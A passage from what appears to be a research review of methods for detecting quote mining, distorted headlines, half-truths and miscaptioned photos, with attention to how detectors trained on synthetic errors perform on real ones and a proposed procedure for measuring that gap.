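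Giving the models the whole study instead of selected passages did not help all of them. GPT-5 rejected 69% of the claims with selected passages and 75% with the full study, while Qwen3-32B dropped from 77% to 73%. With only 84 claims, each one changes the rate by more than a percentage point, and Ghafoor and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences. Most of the models did about as well with the full study, which is encouraging because in a real check nobody would have selected the passages beforehand.

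The prompt made a much bigger difference. When GPT-5 had the full study, it rejected 33% of the claims with a short prompt based on the one from 2024, and 75% with the detailed prompt. Most of the increase came from claims it had answered with "not enough information" when given the short prompt.

This could mean that the detailed prompt helped GPT-5 notice distortions, or that it made the model more likely to label any claim "incorrect". Ghafoor and colleagues tested no true claims, so their figures measure recall but not the false alarm rate, and they acknowledge that a model biased towards "incorrect" would score well. The fallacy control from 2024 suggests that such a bias is a real danger.

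There is some evidence that the models weren't just guessing. The researchers split GPT-5's explanations for its correct rejections into 158 lines of reasoning, each about one fallacy. Only 19% matched the human fact-checker's reasoning, but about 82% either matched it or were different and still valid. For hydroxychloroquine, for instance, GPT-5 raised the same objection as the human expert and added another sound one. However, the tested models also judged relevance and sufficiency, and the one person who checked the explanations against the studies knew which model had written them. Good explanations for rejections also don't show how often the model would find fault with a fair claim.

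### Training on invented fallacies

In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) used Missci to test synthetic training data. They gave a language model passages from misrepresented studies and had it generate more fallacious arguments about them. They then trained small models on the generated arguments and tested the models on the real arguments in Missci. The F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B rose by more than 35 percentage points.

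So training on synthetic examples can improve results on misrepresentations that people made. But the task was much easier than detection. Every test argument contained a fallacy, and the model was given the false assumption and only had to name the type of fallacy. A model could do this very well and still be unable to tell a fair citation from a misleading one.

### Other ways of checking citations

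Many recent citation checkers look for invented or incorrect references rather than misrepresented studies. *CiteAudit* (2026) tests whether a reference exists and whether details such as its title and authors are consistent. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports 97.55% accuracy on 2,450 references, including some whose details a program had altered. Such checks help catch references that a language model has invented, but a misrepresented study would pass because it exists and its citation details are correct.

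Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, look for citations that fail to support the citing statement. Their system follows the chain from the cited paper to the papers it cites and has a language model check each step. They then train a cheaper model to imitate this reasoning, because running a large model on billions of citations would cost too much. Following the chain could help when an author cites a paper for a finding that it only reports second-hand, a problem that adding more context from the cited paper can't resolve. They report better results than earlier methods on three datasets, but the datasets contain ordinary scholarly citations, not excerpts that someone picked to mislead.

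Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 25% of citations in the scientific literature contain inaccuracies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* found that quotation accuracy has not improved since the problem became widely known forty years ago. It also points out that many errors are honest mistakes, made when, for example, an author is short of time or misreads a source.

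Language models make similar errors when they cite sources for their own statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) comes closer to the format of quote mining, because it required models to back their own clinical claims with verbatim quotes. The best models, including GPT-5.4, succeeded for 72% to 78% of claims, while GPT-4.1-mini succeeded for only 13%. When a quote failed to support a claim fully, it usually supported part of the claim rather than being irrelevant.

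In many of these failures, a new search of the sections the model had read found quotes that fully supported the claim. A detector that flags every weak excerpt would raise false alarms in these cases, because the original quotes were poor evidence but the source did support the claim.

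## How well are distorted headlines and half-truths detected?

Researchers have also built detectors for news and politics, where people distort quotations in headlines, make accurate but one-sided claims, or leave important facts out of reports. The test material is useful here because it comes from people instead of a program that deletes text. But none of these tasks is quite the same as quote mining, and the differences affect what the scores mean.

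### Distorted quotes in headlines

Song and colleagues, whose dataset included the earlier headline about a Greek-style debt crisis, made an early direct attempt to detect contextomy. They collected about 400,000 Korean news articles published up to 2019 and drew 2,000 at random. Two journalism students compared the quote in each headline with the quotes in the article, and labelled it "contextomized" if the meaning had changed or "modified" if only the wording had. One headline quoted a speaker telling people to avoid unnecessary gatherings altogether. The speaker had said that the aim was to avoid gatherings, appointments and outings, not to ban some activities and permit others. The students labelled this quote "modified", so they accepted fair shortening.

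The labels are probably reliable. After two weeks of training, the students reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa) on 200 articles, then divided the rest between them.

Song and colleagues excluded any headline whose quote appears word for word as a quote in the article, because a plain text search can find those. That removed a fifth of the sample and left 1,600 headlines, of which 814 were contextomized and 786 were modified.

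A mined quote usually matches its source word for word, so the headlines that Song and colleagues left out are the most relevant ones for quote mining. Their task is therefore closer to detecting misquotation. Headlines that copy only part of a longer quote could have stayed in the dataset, but Song and colleagues don't report how many did.

### Learning which quotes match

Their method, QuoteCSE, relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. QuoteCSE learns its embeddings from articles that nobody has labelled:

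1. Take the quote in the headline and find the most similar quote in the article. Treat the two as a match.
2. Discard the article if their similarity is below 0.75 (on a scale where 1 is the maximum), because the headline may be contextomized.
3. Choose another quote from the same article at random and treat it as a non-match. Quotes from other articles are also non-matches.
4. Adjust the embeddings so that the headline quote moves closer to its match and further from the non-matches.

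Training reduces this quantity for each headline:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the headline quote and its match. The sum covers the match and all the non-matches in a batch of 16 articles. The constant τ, set at 0.05, makes small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. As a simplified example, suppose there is only one non-match and the match has a similarity of 0.90. If the non-match also has a similarity of 0.90, the loss is 0.69. If its similarity drops to 0.80, the loss falls to 0.13.

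Training without non-matches from the same article lowered the F1 for detecting contextomized quotes from 0.77 to 0.67. These non-matches share the headline's topic, so the model has to learn finer differences in meaning.

Song and colleagues turned the embeddings into a detector by training a small classifier on the human labels. The classifier compares the headline quote with the most similar quote in the article. They trained it on 80% of the labelled headlines and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this 15 times with different splits. In the table, AUC is the chance that a contextomized headline gets a higher score than a modified one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

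| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT embeddings, not adapted to the task | 0.665 | 0.662 |
| SimCSE, an earlier way of training embeddings, on the same headlines | 0.690 | 0.686 |
| BERT fine-tuned on the human labels | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| QuoteCSE | 0.770 | 0.768 |

QuoteCSE's F1 score is only 0.016 higher than fine-tuned BERT's. If these scores are for the contextomized class, which the paper doesn't specify, a detector that flagged every headline would score 0.67.

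The classifier learned from human-labelled headlines in the same sample that supplied the test headlines. The 0.77 score therefore measures how well it recognises headlines like those it learned from, and can't show whether a detector trained on artificial examples would work on real ones. QuoteCSE also compares quotes only with other quotes, without using the rest of the article, and has no access to the full speech or interview.

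### False alarms on merged quotes

Headline writers often merge several quotes into one, which caused many of QuoteCSE's false alarms. For the headline "Prison-like conditions... Poor food", the article quoted the speaker as saying that living in Sapporo felt like being in prison, and separately that the food was poor. The headline is fair, but QuoteCSE compares it with one quote at a time, and neither quote covers the whole headline. A detector of mined quotes would face a similar problem with joined excerpts, some of which are misleading (as in the Eldredge and Tattersall case) and some harmless.

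Song and colleagues also ran QuoteCSE on 10,055 articles from July and August 2021 and checked the 100 headlines it scored highest. Contextomized headlines made up 70% of the top 20, and precision levelled off at around 60% further down the list. The SimCSE version stayed below 55%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because contextomized quotes were already common. They made up 41% of the original 2,000 headlines, or 51% excluding identical quotes. If the 2021 headlines were similar, picking at random would have given a precision of 40% to 50%. Recall is unknown because nobody checked the headlines with low scores. The check is still valuable because the headlines were new and came from a much larger set of articles.

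### Half-truths in politics

A half-truth is an accurate claim that misleads by leaving something out. It resembles a mined quote, whose words are also genuine. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had a model sort claims into true, half-true and false, using statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and the fact-checkers' justifications.

In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) went further by marking which facts each claim left out. Their dataset, PolitiFact-Hidden, has 14,994 political claims. PolitiFact suits this purpose because its journalists consider completeness as well as accuracy, so a claim rated "True" must leave out nothing important. Tang and colleagues reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to three labels and took the test claims from 2020 to 2025 so that they would be newer than the training claims.

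| PolitiFact rating | Label in the dataset | Test claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 93 |
| Mostly True, Half True | Half-true | 406 |
| Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | False | 1,501 |

The evidence for each claim is PolitiFact's article about it, without the final section that gives the ruling. A sentence of evidence is "presented" if the claim contains its information, and "hidden" if it is relevant but the claim leaves it out. Most hidden evidence is harmless. A hidden sentence is "critical" only if it would make the claim's implied message much less plausible.

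Tang and colleagues also built TRACER, which takes a verdict from an ordinary fact-checking system and reconsiders it in three stages:

1. **Evidence alignment.** A trained classifier sorts the sentences of evidence into presented and hidden.
2. **Intent generation.** A language model infers the message that the claim is meant to convey.
3. **Causality analysis.** The model lists assumptions behind that message and judges whether the message would become less likely if each assumption were false. TRACER then searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict the assumptions that matter.

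A final prompt gives the language model this evidence and lets it change the verdict.

One claim was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had risen, and the ordinary system rated the claim true. TRACER inferred that the speaker meant to blame Obama's policies. It then found evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the rating to half-true.

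TRACER's separate step for inferring intent could help detect quote mining. People who mine quotes often print the excerpt and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. "Darwin wrote that the idea seems absurd" is accurate, but it falsely implies that he rejected his own theory. A detector that scores only the stated claim would miss this. TRACER would try to infer the implied message first, though it could also infer one that the speaker never intended.

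### How much TRACER helped

Tang and colleagues added TRACER to two existing methods. HiSS splits a claim into parts and checks each one, and chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step before giving a verdict. The table gives results for half-true claims in the test set. The false alarm rate is the share of all other claims that the system wrongly labelled half-true. These rates were calculated from the published precision and recall.

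| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 37.9% | 53.7% | 44.4 | 8% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% | 60.5 | 14% |
| Chain of thought | 63.8% | 45.0% | 52.8 | 20% |
| Chain of thought with TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% | 60.2 | 21% |

The largest gain was 16 F1 points, with HiSS. The higher false alarm rate shows that TRACER partly labelled more claims half-true. But its precision also rose slightly, whereas flagging claims indiscriminately would have lowered it. The four other systems in the comparison scored between 10.0 and 43.1.

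Overall accuracy is a poor guide on this test because three-quarters of the claims are false. Always answering "false" would score 75%, which is higher than those four systems and close to HiSS alone, at 78.3%. HiSS with TRACER scored 81.9%.

These false alarm rates were measured on claims that weren't half-true, and most of those were false. Judging a quote-mining detector requires the false alarm rate on fair claims. The test set has only 93 true claims, and HiSS with TRACER had an F1 of just 46.6 on them, so it is unclear how often TRACER would flag a fair claim as leaving something out.

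Tang and colleagues also added the parts of TRACER to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the intent raised F1 on half-truths from 44.4 to 50.9, and breaking the intent down into assumptions raised F1 to 61.2. This caused more false alarms, though, and macro F1 over the three classes fell from 64.7 to 61.7. Testing which assumptions mattered raised macro F1 to 65.7 and lowered F1 on half-truths by less than a point.

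The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, which are well behind current models. A newer model might do better without any of these stages.

### Hidden evidence that a journalist has already found

In MissciPlus, the passages that undermine a claim come from the misrepresented study itself, while the hidden evidence in PolitiFact-Hidden comes from the fact-checker's article. Before TRACER processes a claim, a journalist has already worked out what might be missing, looked it up and written it down in plain language.

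For the claim about utility bills, for example, one of the sentences TRACER found says that trends "were not radically different between the Bush and Obama administrations", which is close to a complete answer to the claim. A speaker's own source would more likely be a table of electricity prices, and a detector would have to derive the comparison from it.

Tang and colleagues removed the ruling section from PolitiFact articles, but journalists' comments earlier in an article may also give away the verdict. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, measured how much such comments help. They manually deleted commentary, and any analysis added after the claim was made, from the articles on 2,982 PolitiFact claims. In one article about a photo of a crash, they deleted the remark that the picture "is being mischaracterized" and kept the facts about where and when the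 photographer took it.

The macro F1 of the tested language models fell by 22% on average. The drop could be smaller on PolitiFact-Hidden, which already excludes the rulings. The problem may also affect half-truths less, since the deletions shortened their evidence by 14%, compared with 25% for false claims. Even so, TRACER's absolute scores probably overstate how well a detector would do with only the source. Its gain over HiSS is harder to judge, because both systems had the same articles.

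PolitiFact's journalists decided the ratings, but GPT-4o-mini did most of the other labelling. It labelled which sentences were relevant and whether the claim already contained them, and a second model was used for borderline cases. People checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 88%. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the intents from PolitiFact's rulings and rated their quality. In a check of 100 intents, people confirmed 92% to 99% of its favourable ratings, depending on the criterion. These percentages don't show how many good intents it rejected.

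PolitiFact-Hidden tests whether a program can recognise that an omission matters, which a quote-mining detector also needs to do. It doesn't test whether the program can find the passage that undermines a claim in an unedited source. The claims usually aren't quotations either, so there may be no excerpt to expand. The marked evidence could still be useful for training.

### Important facts missing from news reports

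Other systems look for omissions by comparing news reports. The system in Jaradat, Zhang and Li's *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) pools all the sentences from a group of articles about the same event and scores how important each one is to the event. If an article contains nothing similar to an important sentence, the system counts that sentence as cherry-picked, meaning that the article left it out.

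Cherry, the dataset built to train the scoring model, has 3,346 examples from 82 controversial events. A professor and nine doctoral students read a fairly neutral article on each event and rated groups of similar sentences for importance. The dataset includes only sentences with at least three ratings and 75% agreement. This makes the labels cleaner but removes sentences whose importance people dispute, which may be common in controversial stories.

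Adding 100 words from another article raised a BERT model's accuracy from 62% to 85%. When it saw only the sentence, the model did slightly worse than always answering "very important", which would be right for about 64% of the examples. The best model read 500 words and reached an F1 of 89%. A combined summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as context from a neutral one.

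The 89% applies only to judging whether a sentence is important. To test the complete system, Jaradat and colleagues ran it on 2,453 new events, counted each news outlet's omissions and compared the counts with published ratings of political bias. The correlation was 0.32 with AllSides ratings and 0.28 with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Outlets on the left averaged 15.1 omissions per article, but centre-right outlets averaged slightly fewer than the two centre outlets.

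Bias ratings are an indirect test because they cover loaded wording as well as omissions. Also, an outlet that publishes short articles would leave out more facts without necessarily misleading anyone. Jaradat and colleagues did not have people judge whether the articles their system flagged were misleading, so its recall and false alarm rate are unknown.

The method would also need a major change before it could detect quote mining. A one-sentence excerpt leaves out nearly every important statement in a book, so a detector that looked for missing important statements would flag almost every quotation. The detector would instead have to look for missing statements that matter to the claim. Cherry's approach could help more when the correcting fact is outside the source, because it searches other publications.

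### Reasons for leaving something out

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system for detecting misinformation that also uses other news reports. The system compares a social media post with similar articles from the preceding days, and a language model infers what the post left out and why. OmiGraph arranges the pieces of text in a network, with the inferred reasons as links between them. It combines the result with an ordinary misinformation detector to decide whether the post is real or fake.

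*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the inferred reasons with short descriptions of the missing facts. Both systems use the same 6,483 English items from Twitter and fact-checking sites and the same 39,066 Chinese posts from Weibo. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

| Detector | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.1 | 78.5 |
| BERT with OmiGraph | 75.3 | 84.1 |
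| Best detector combined with OmiGraph | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Latent Causal Void | 78.6 | 88.7 |
| Latent Causal Void without other articles | 74.2 | 84.4 |

Adding OmiGraph improved every detector that Wang and colleagues tried, though the exact gains are uncertain because BERT's two class scores on the English data average 72.0, not the 71.1 reported as its macro F1. But the items are labelled only "real" or "fake", not by whether they leave anything out, so a system can score well by recognising fabricated stories or the style of fake posts. Latent Causal Void still scored 74.2 on the English data when it had no other articles to compare.

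For situations where no news articles are available, Wang and colleagues had a language model make up the information that a post might have omitted. With this made-up information, BERT scored 73.4 or 74.2 on the English data, depending on the prompt, compared with 75.3 for OmiGraph with real articles. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding a real omission, which is another reason the gains are hard to interpret.

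The reasons OmiGraph infers for omissions are sometimes unfair. In a genuine Chinese post, a local power company described an inspection of its equipment. OmiGraph found an article about tight power supplies in southern China and inferred that the company had left this out to keep people from worrying. The prompt may encourage such accusations, since it describes omissions as intentional. A quote-mining detector doesn't need to judge motives, so it can skip this step.

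The English posts are also short, averaging about 1.4 sentences, and a typical one is a complete statement, whereas a mined quote is an excerpt from a longer text. OmiGraph and Latent Causal Void therefore never have to search a quotation's source for a passage that undermines it.

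## Has a drop from synthetic to real errors been measured?

Apparently nobody has measured this drop for quote mining. A brief search of preprints found no study that trains or tunes a detector on deleted context and then tests it on excerpts that people selected, though the search could easily have missed one.

The nearest papers lack part of the comparison between synthetic and real errors. Song and colleagues trained and tested their detector on headlines from the same human-labelled sample. Li and colleagues studied omissions that people made. In one of their examples, a headline blames a mayor's speech for street protests and leaves out the stalled union negotiations that had triggered them. But they labelled items only as real or fake, and they made no deletions of their own for comparison.

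Scores from existing datasets can't be compared directly either, because labels with the same name can mean different things. Huang and colleagues used two sets of citations, and in one they counted partly supported citations as contradictions.

Researchers have measured similar drops in other tasks between test sets with program-generated errors and test sets with real ones.

### Errors in summaries

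A summary contains a factual error if the article it summarises doesn't support it. Labelled examples of such errors were scarce in 2019, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had a program make them. It took sentences from news articles and did one of the following:

- replaced a name or number with another from the same article
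- swapped a pronoun, such as "his" for "your"
- added or removed "not"

For example, "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" became "Snow wasn't predicted". For correct examples, the program kept the original sentence or paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on both kinds of examples and called the detector FactCC.

FactCC scored 74% balanced accuracy on 503 hand-labelled sentences from summaries written by ten language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct sentences that the detector accepts, so guessing scores 50%. BERT scored only about 52% when it was trained on existing entailment or fact-checking datasets instead. Artificial errors designed for the task were therefore better training material than human-written examples from a different task.

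In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared detectors' scores on synthetic and real errors. They made one training set with FactCC's method. For the other, they had a model paraphrase each summary and kept its tenth-best paraphrase, which was more likely to contain a mistake. They trained three detectors on each set, then tested them on new synthetic errors of the same kind and on errors in real summaries.

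The summaries came from two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries condense a BBC article into one sentence and rephrase it much more freely. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three detectors.

| Training errors | News collection | New synthetic errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and negations | CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8–96.4% | 72.3–76.7% |
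| Tenth-best paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 91.2–97.8% | 64.4–72.1% |
| Swaps and negations | XSum | 94.3–96.1% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | XSum | 95.9–97.9% | 51.6–54.2% |

The drop was 19 to 27 percentage points on CNN/Daily Mail and 42 to 45 points on XSum, where the detectors were barely better than guessing. These figures combine recall and false alarms, so they don't show how much of the drop was in recall.

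Goyal and Durrett attribute the drop to the kinds of errors involved. When they sorted 100 XSum summaries by hand, 60% of the errors introduced information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's program takes its replacement names and numbers from the article, so a detector trained on its swaps gets few examples of invented information. Most of the CNN/Daily Mail errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

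The labels may also explain some of the XSum drop. The original human-written summaries count as correct in the synthetic training data, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about 75% of those in XSum are noisy or inaccurate. The program therefore probably labelled many faulty summaries as correct in both the training data and the synthetic test set, while the real test set uses human labels.

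Training on real errors helped, but only within one collection. With 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, the best detector reached 78.7% on XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, none of the detectors trained this way exceeded 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for one trained on artificial swaps. Switching news collections can evidently hurt performance as much as switching from synthetic errors to real ones. Within XSum, a detector trained without errors from the summarisation model under test did about as well as one trained with them.

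Goyal and Durrett also tracked accuracy during training. It rose steadily on synthetic errors but fluctuated widely on real ones, so a developer who keeps the version with the best synthetic score could easily choose one that does poorly on real errors.

These detectors are small and long outdated. The errors also differ from quote mining. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) lists the error types that earlier papers studied, such as wrong numbers, wrong names and misplaced negations. All of these put something false into the summary, which a detector can check against the article, whereas the words of a mined quote are accurate.

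### Genuine photos with misleading captions

A real photo with a false caption is closer to quote mining. The photo is unaltered, like the excerpt, and it misleads because of the claim attached to it.

*NewsCLIPpings* (2021) is a large set of synthetic examples in which a program pairs a news caption with the photo from a similar story. For example, it pairs a caption about a Pakistani army helicopter evacuating flood survivors with a photo of flood victims wading towards a boat.

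Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, built a test set of 1,000 pairs from 338 fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters. It has three classes:

- **True:** 338 photos with accurate captions.
- **Miscaptioned:** the same 338 photos with the false captions that the fact-checkers had debunked.
- **Out of context:** 324 of the accurate captions with a related but wrong photo.

One photo shows a railway bridge that collapsed in Russia in June 2020. The false caption says the bridge collapsed in 2022 during the war in Ukraine. The wrong photo shows a collapsed bridge in Chile.

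A detector trained on NewsCLIPpings scored 84.3% on new examples from that dataset. On VERITE, it scored 72.0% at separating true pairs from out-of-context pairs but only 54.6% at separating true pairs from miscaptioned ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used an image search to find the wrong photos for the out-of-context pairs, so these pairs are not real misinformation. Like the synthetic pairs, they put a true caption beside the wrong photo, and the drop was 12 points. The drop was 30 points for the miscaptioned pairs, which have a different fault. The kind of error may therefore matter more than whether a program made it.

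Papadopoulos and colleagues also reworded the false captions to match the style of the true ones, which changes the test in another way. A detector trained on misleading captions from Reddit still scored 64.8% on true and miscaptioned pairs without seeing the photos, so some clues in the wording remained.

*SAFE-MR* (2026) trains on NewsCLIPpings and keeps VERITE out of training and tuning, which is a sensible way to test transfer. But it merges the two kinds of misleading pair into one class, and a single score for that class could hide a difference as large as the one between 72.0% and 54.6%.

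### Recall and false alarms on real photos

*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) comes closest to measuring a transfer gap, because it reports results for misleading and accurate captions separately. Its real test set, 5Pils-OOC, has 624 photos from fact-checks, mostly set in East Africa and South Asia. Each photo appears once with the misleading caption that the fact-checkers examined and once with an accurate caption.

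Tonglet and colleagues tested three existing detectors and their own method, COVE. COVE first works out a photo's context, such as its date, place and event, from web pages, Wikipedia and the image itself. A language model then compares the caption with that context. For this step, they tried Llama 3 without further training and DeBERTa, a smaller model that they trained on NewsCLIPpings. The false alarm rates in the table are 100% minus the published recall on accurate captions.

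| Detector | Recall, synthetic | False alarms, synthetic | Recall, real | False alarms, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 93.3% | 12.7% | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| AITR | 92.1% | 5.2% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| SNIFFER | 84.4% | 7.7% | 26.1% | 13.6% |
| COVE with DeBERTa | 91.8% | 16.0% | 65.9% | 52.4% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 89.9% | 16.5% | 83.3% | 67.0% |

AITR's recall fell by 68 points even though its false alarm rate more than tripled. A stricter threshold could bring false alarms back down to 5.2% but couldn't raise recall, so the gap at equal false alarm rates would be at least 68 points. COVE with Llama 3 lost less than 7 points of recall, but it flagged two-thirds of the accurate captions, so the small drop in recall isn't enough to show that it transfers well.

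Tonglet and colleagues then gave the two language models each photo's true context, so that the models only had to judge the caption.

| Model given the true context | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, without further training | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| DeBERTa, trained on NewsCLIPpings | 88.9% | 61.4% |

Llama 3 had almost no trouble once it had the right context, and its false alarm rate was below 3% on both sets. Its earlier failure on real photos therefore came mostly from wrong or missing context. DeBERTa still missed many misleading captions, and Tonglet and colleagues suspect that training on synthetic mismatches is to blame. (The false alarm rates in this experiment reveal little, because the accurate captions and the "true context" largely come from each other.)

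The 68-point drop can't all be due to the change from synthetic to real errors, because much else changed. The real photos are of lower quality, and GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions. Some of the web evidence is in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi or Telugu, and few of the web pages had captions, so the detectors had to use the pages' titles as evidence.

In a sample of COVE's results, a third of the errors on real photos came from matching a photo to the wrong Wikipedia entry. This never happened in the NewsCLIPpings sample. Tonglet and colleagues say the problem is especially pronounced for African and South Asian photos.

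Two of the older detectors, RED-DOT and AITR, had also learned a shortcut, labelling every item with captions from the web as misleading regardless of the captions' content.

### Hallucination detection in 2025 and 2026

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that its source or the known facts don't support. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts tests for detecting hallucinations by where the errors come from. Natural tests collect errors that models make in ordinary use, and synthetic tests contain errors or misleading evidence that somebody constructed. Semi-natural tests collect errors that models make when deliberately provoked, for example by withholding the context needed to answer a question.

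By analogy, the snippets in Ought's and Parrish and colleagues' experiments are semi-natural. People chose them, but only because researchers had asked them to.

Belikova and Rykov warn that scores on synthetic tests don't necessarily transfer to natural errors. They base this on how the tests are built and did not run a transfer experiment. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on Sinhala-to-English translation, reports a similar argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from those of real translation systems.

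Belikova and Rykov show that the scoring method alone can create a difference in scores. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, named entities or sentences. A drop from synthetic to real errors is therefore meaningful only if both tests are scored the same way.

Detectors trained on synthetic errors sometimes catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B on peer reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024, after a language model had inserted hallucinations into them. The detector then checked 1,161 real reviews from a different conference, NeurIPS 2024, in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. It caught all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%.

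At that false alarm rate the transfer gap can't be positive, because the detector caught all 20 real errors. But with so few errors, a detector with a true recall of 83% would still have about a 2% chance of catching them all. The false alarms would also be a burden in practice. If the rate applies to the other 1,141 reviews, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and only 7% of its flags were correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but a gap might then appear.

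Both sets of reviews come from machine-learning conferences in the same year, which probably helped. The detector also did nearly as well on hallucinations inserted by language models other than the one used for its training data, so it had not learned only that model's patterns. However, the models all received the same instructions for inserting them.

*HalluGen* (2025) reports partial transfer from synthetic to real errors in image restoration, where a model reconstructs a clean image from a degraded one and may invent details. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) of a detector trained on synthetic hallucinations.

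| Test material | AUC |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, inconsistent with the degraded image | 0.91 |
| Synthetic, consistent with the degraded image | 0.77 |
| Real restorations | 0.73 |

The score on real errors is 0.18 lower than on the easier synthetic errors, but only 0.04 lower than on the harder ones.

### Which lessons apply to excerpts?

We can't estimate the drop for quote mining from the drop in another task. The results range from perfect recall on 20 real errors to a loss of at least 68 points, and each experiment changed other things besides the source of the errors.

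A high score on the kind of errors a detector was trained on doesn't show that it will catch real ones. Goyal and Durrett's detectors scored above 90% on new synthetic errors, but on real errors one scored 77% and another 51%. Atanasova and colleagues also measured their gains from training on deletions with the same kind of errors they used for training.

A detector that prompts a general language model might avoid some of this damage, as Llama 3 did when it had the true context. But it can still be affected if a developer uses deletions to choose the window w and the threshold t, because that fits the detector to deletions even without training the model.

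Missing context is easier to find for excerpts than for photos. Much of an excerpt's missing context is in its source, while a photo's is scattered across the web and may be in another language. If failed web searches caused much of the drop for photos, the drop for excerpts could be smaller.

Judging the context may be harder for excerpts than for photo captions. A caption with the wrong date directly conflicts with the photo's true date, but the context of a mined quote may only weaken the claim, as the mention of cell cultures does in the chloroquine study from MissciPlus. Llama 3's 92% recall with the true context is therefore probably higher than its recall would be on quote mining.

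## How can the gap be measured for a given detector?

To measure the gap for a particular detector, a developer needs a few hundred real cases and a deletion test made from the same sources. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Collect misleading excerpts that people chose, from several kinds of source.
2. Pair each one with a fair excerpt from the same source, and run the deletion program on that source too.
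3. Have annotators read the whole source and record what each excerpt leaves out and how far away it is.
4. Set aside some of the sources and use only those to choose the threshold.
5. Check which quotes the model already knows.
6. Compare recall on deletions and on real excerpts at the same false alarm rate.
7. Work out how much of the gap comes from the mix of omissions, then repeat the test with other window sizes.

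### Collecting and pairing excerpts

The public collections are a good start, but they hold only cases notorious enough for somebody to expose. To find obscure ones, a developer can choose some books, opinion columns and advertisements in advance and check every quotation in them. Medical research may supply more ordinary cases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* found 46 studies that had together checked 32,000 quotations or references. Many of those will be paraphrases, which need a separate score.

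Checking every quotation is expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, report paying about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators to check claims from language models' answers against web pages. If 2% of quotations are mined, finding 200 takes about 10,000 checks, or $75,000 at that price, and books take much longer to read than web pages. Most developers will therefore have to combine notorious cases with a smaller number found by checking every quotation. They should report recall on each group separately, and count a widely copied excerpt only once.

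The paired fair excerpt keeps the author and subject the same, so a detector can't do well by flagging every remark about gaps in the fossil record. Sometimes the same quotation can be both the misleading excerpt and the fair one, with a different claim each time, as Darwin's "absurd" sentence can. Some fair excerpts should have context that qualifies them slightly, since those are likely to cause false alarms in practice.

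The deletion items should come from the program whose test scores the developer wants to check. Some of its deletions will be harmless, and these are worth keeping as the fair items of the deletion test, so that a detector can't use traces of editing to tell fair items from misleading ones.

### What annotators should record

Two annotators read each source independently and decide whether it supports the claim. They shouldn't see a published debunking first, because it would give them the answer. For each misleading excerpt they then record:

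- the form of the omission, such as a missing clause, a distant passage or somebody else's opinion
- the undermining passage, or passages
- the smallest window w that brings in enough text to overturn the claim
- whether the source is enough on its own, or the reader needs outside facts

The window is a better measure than the distance to the nearest undermining sentence, because the context is sometimes scattered and one sentence of it may not be enough.

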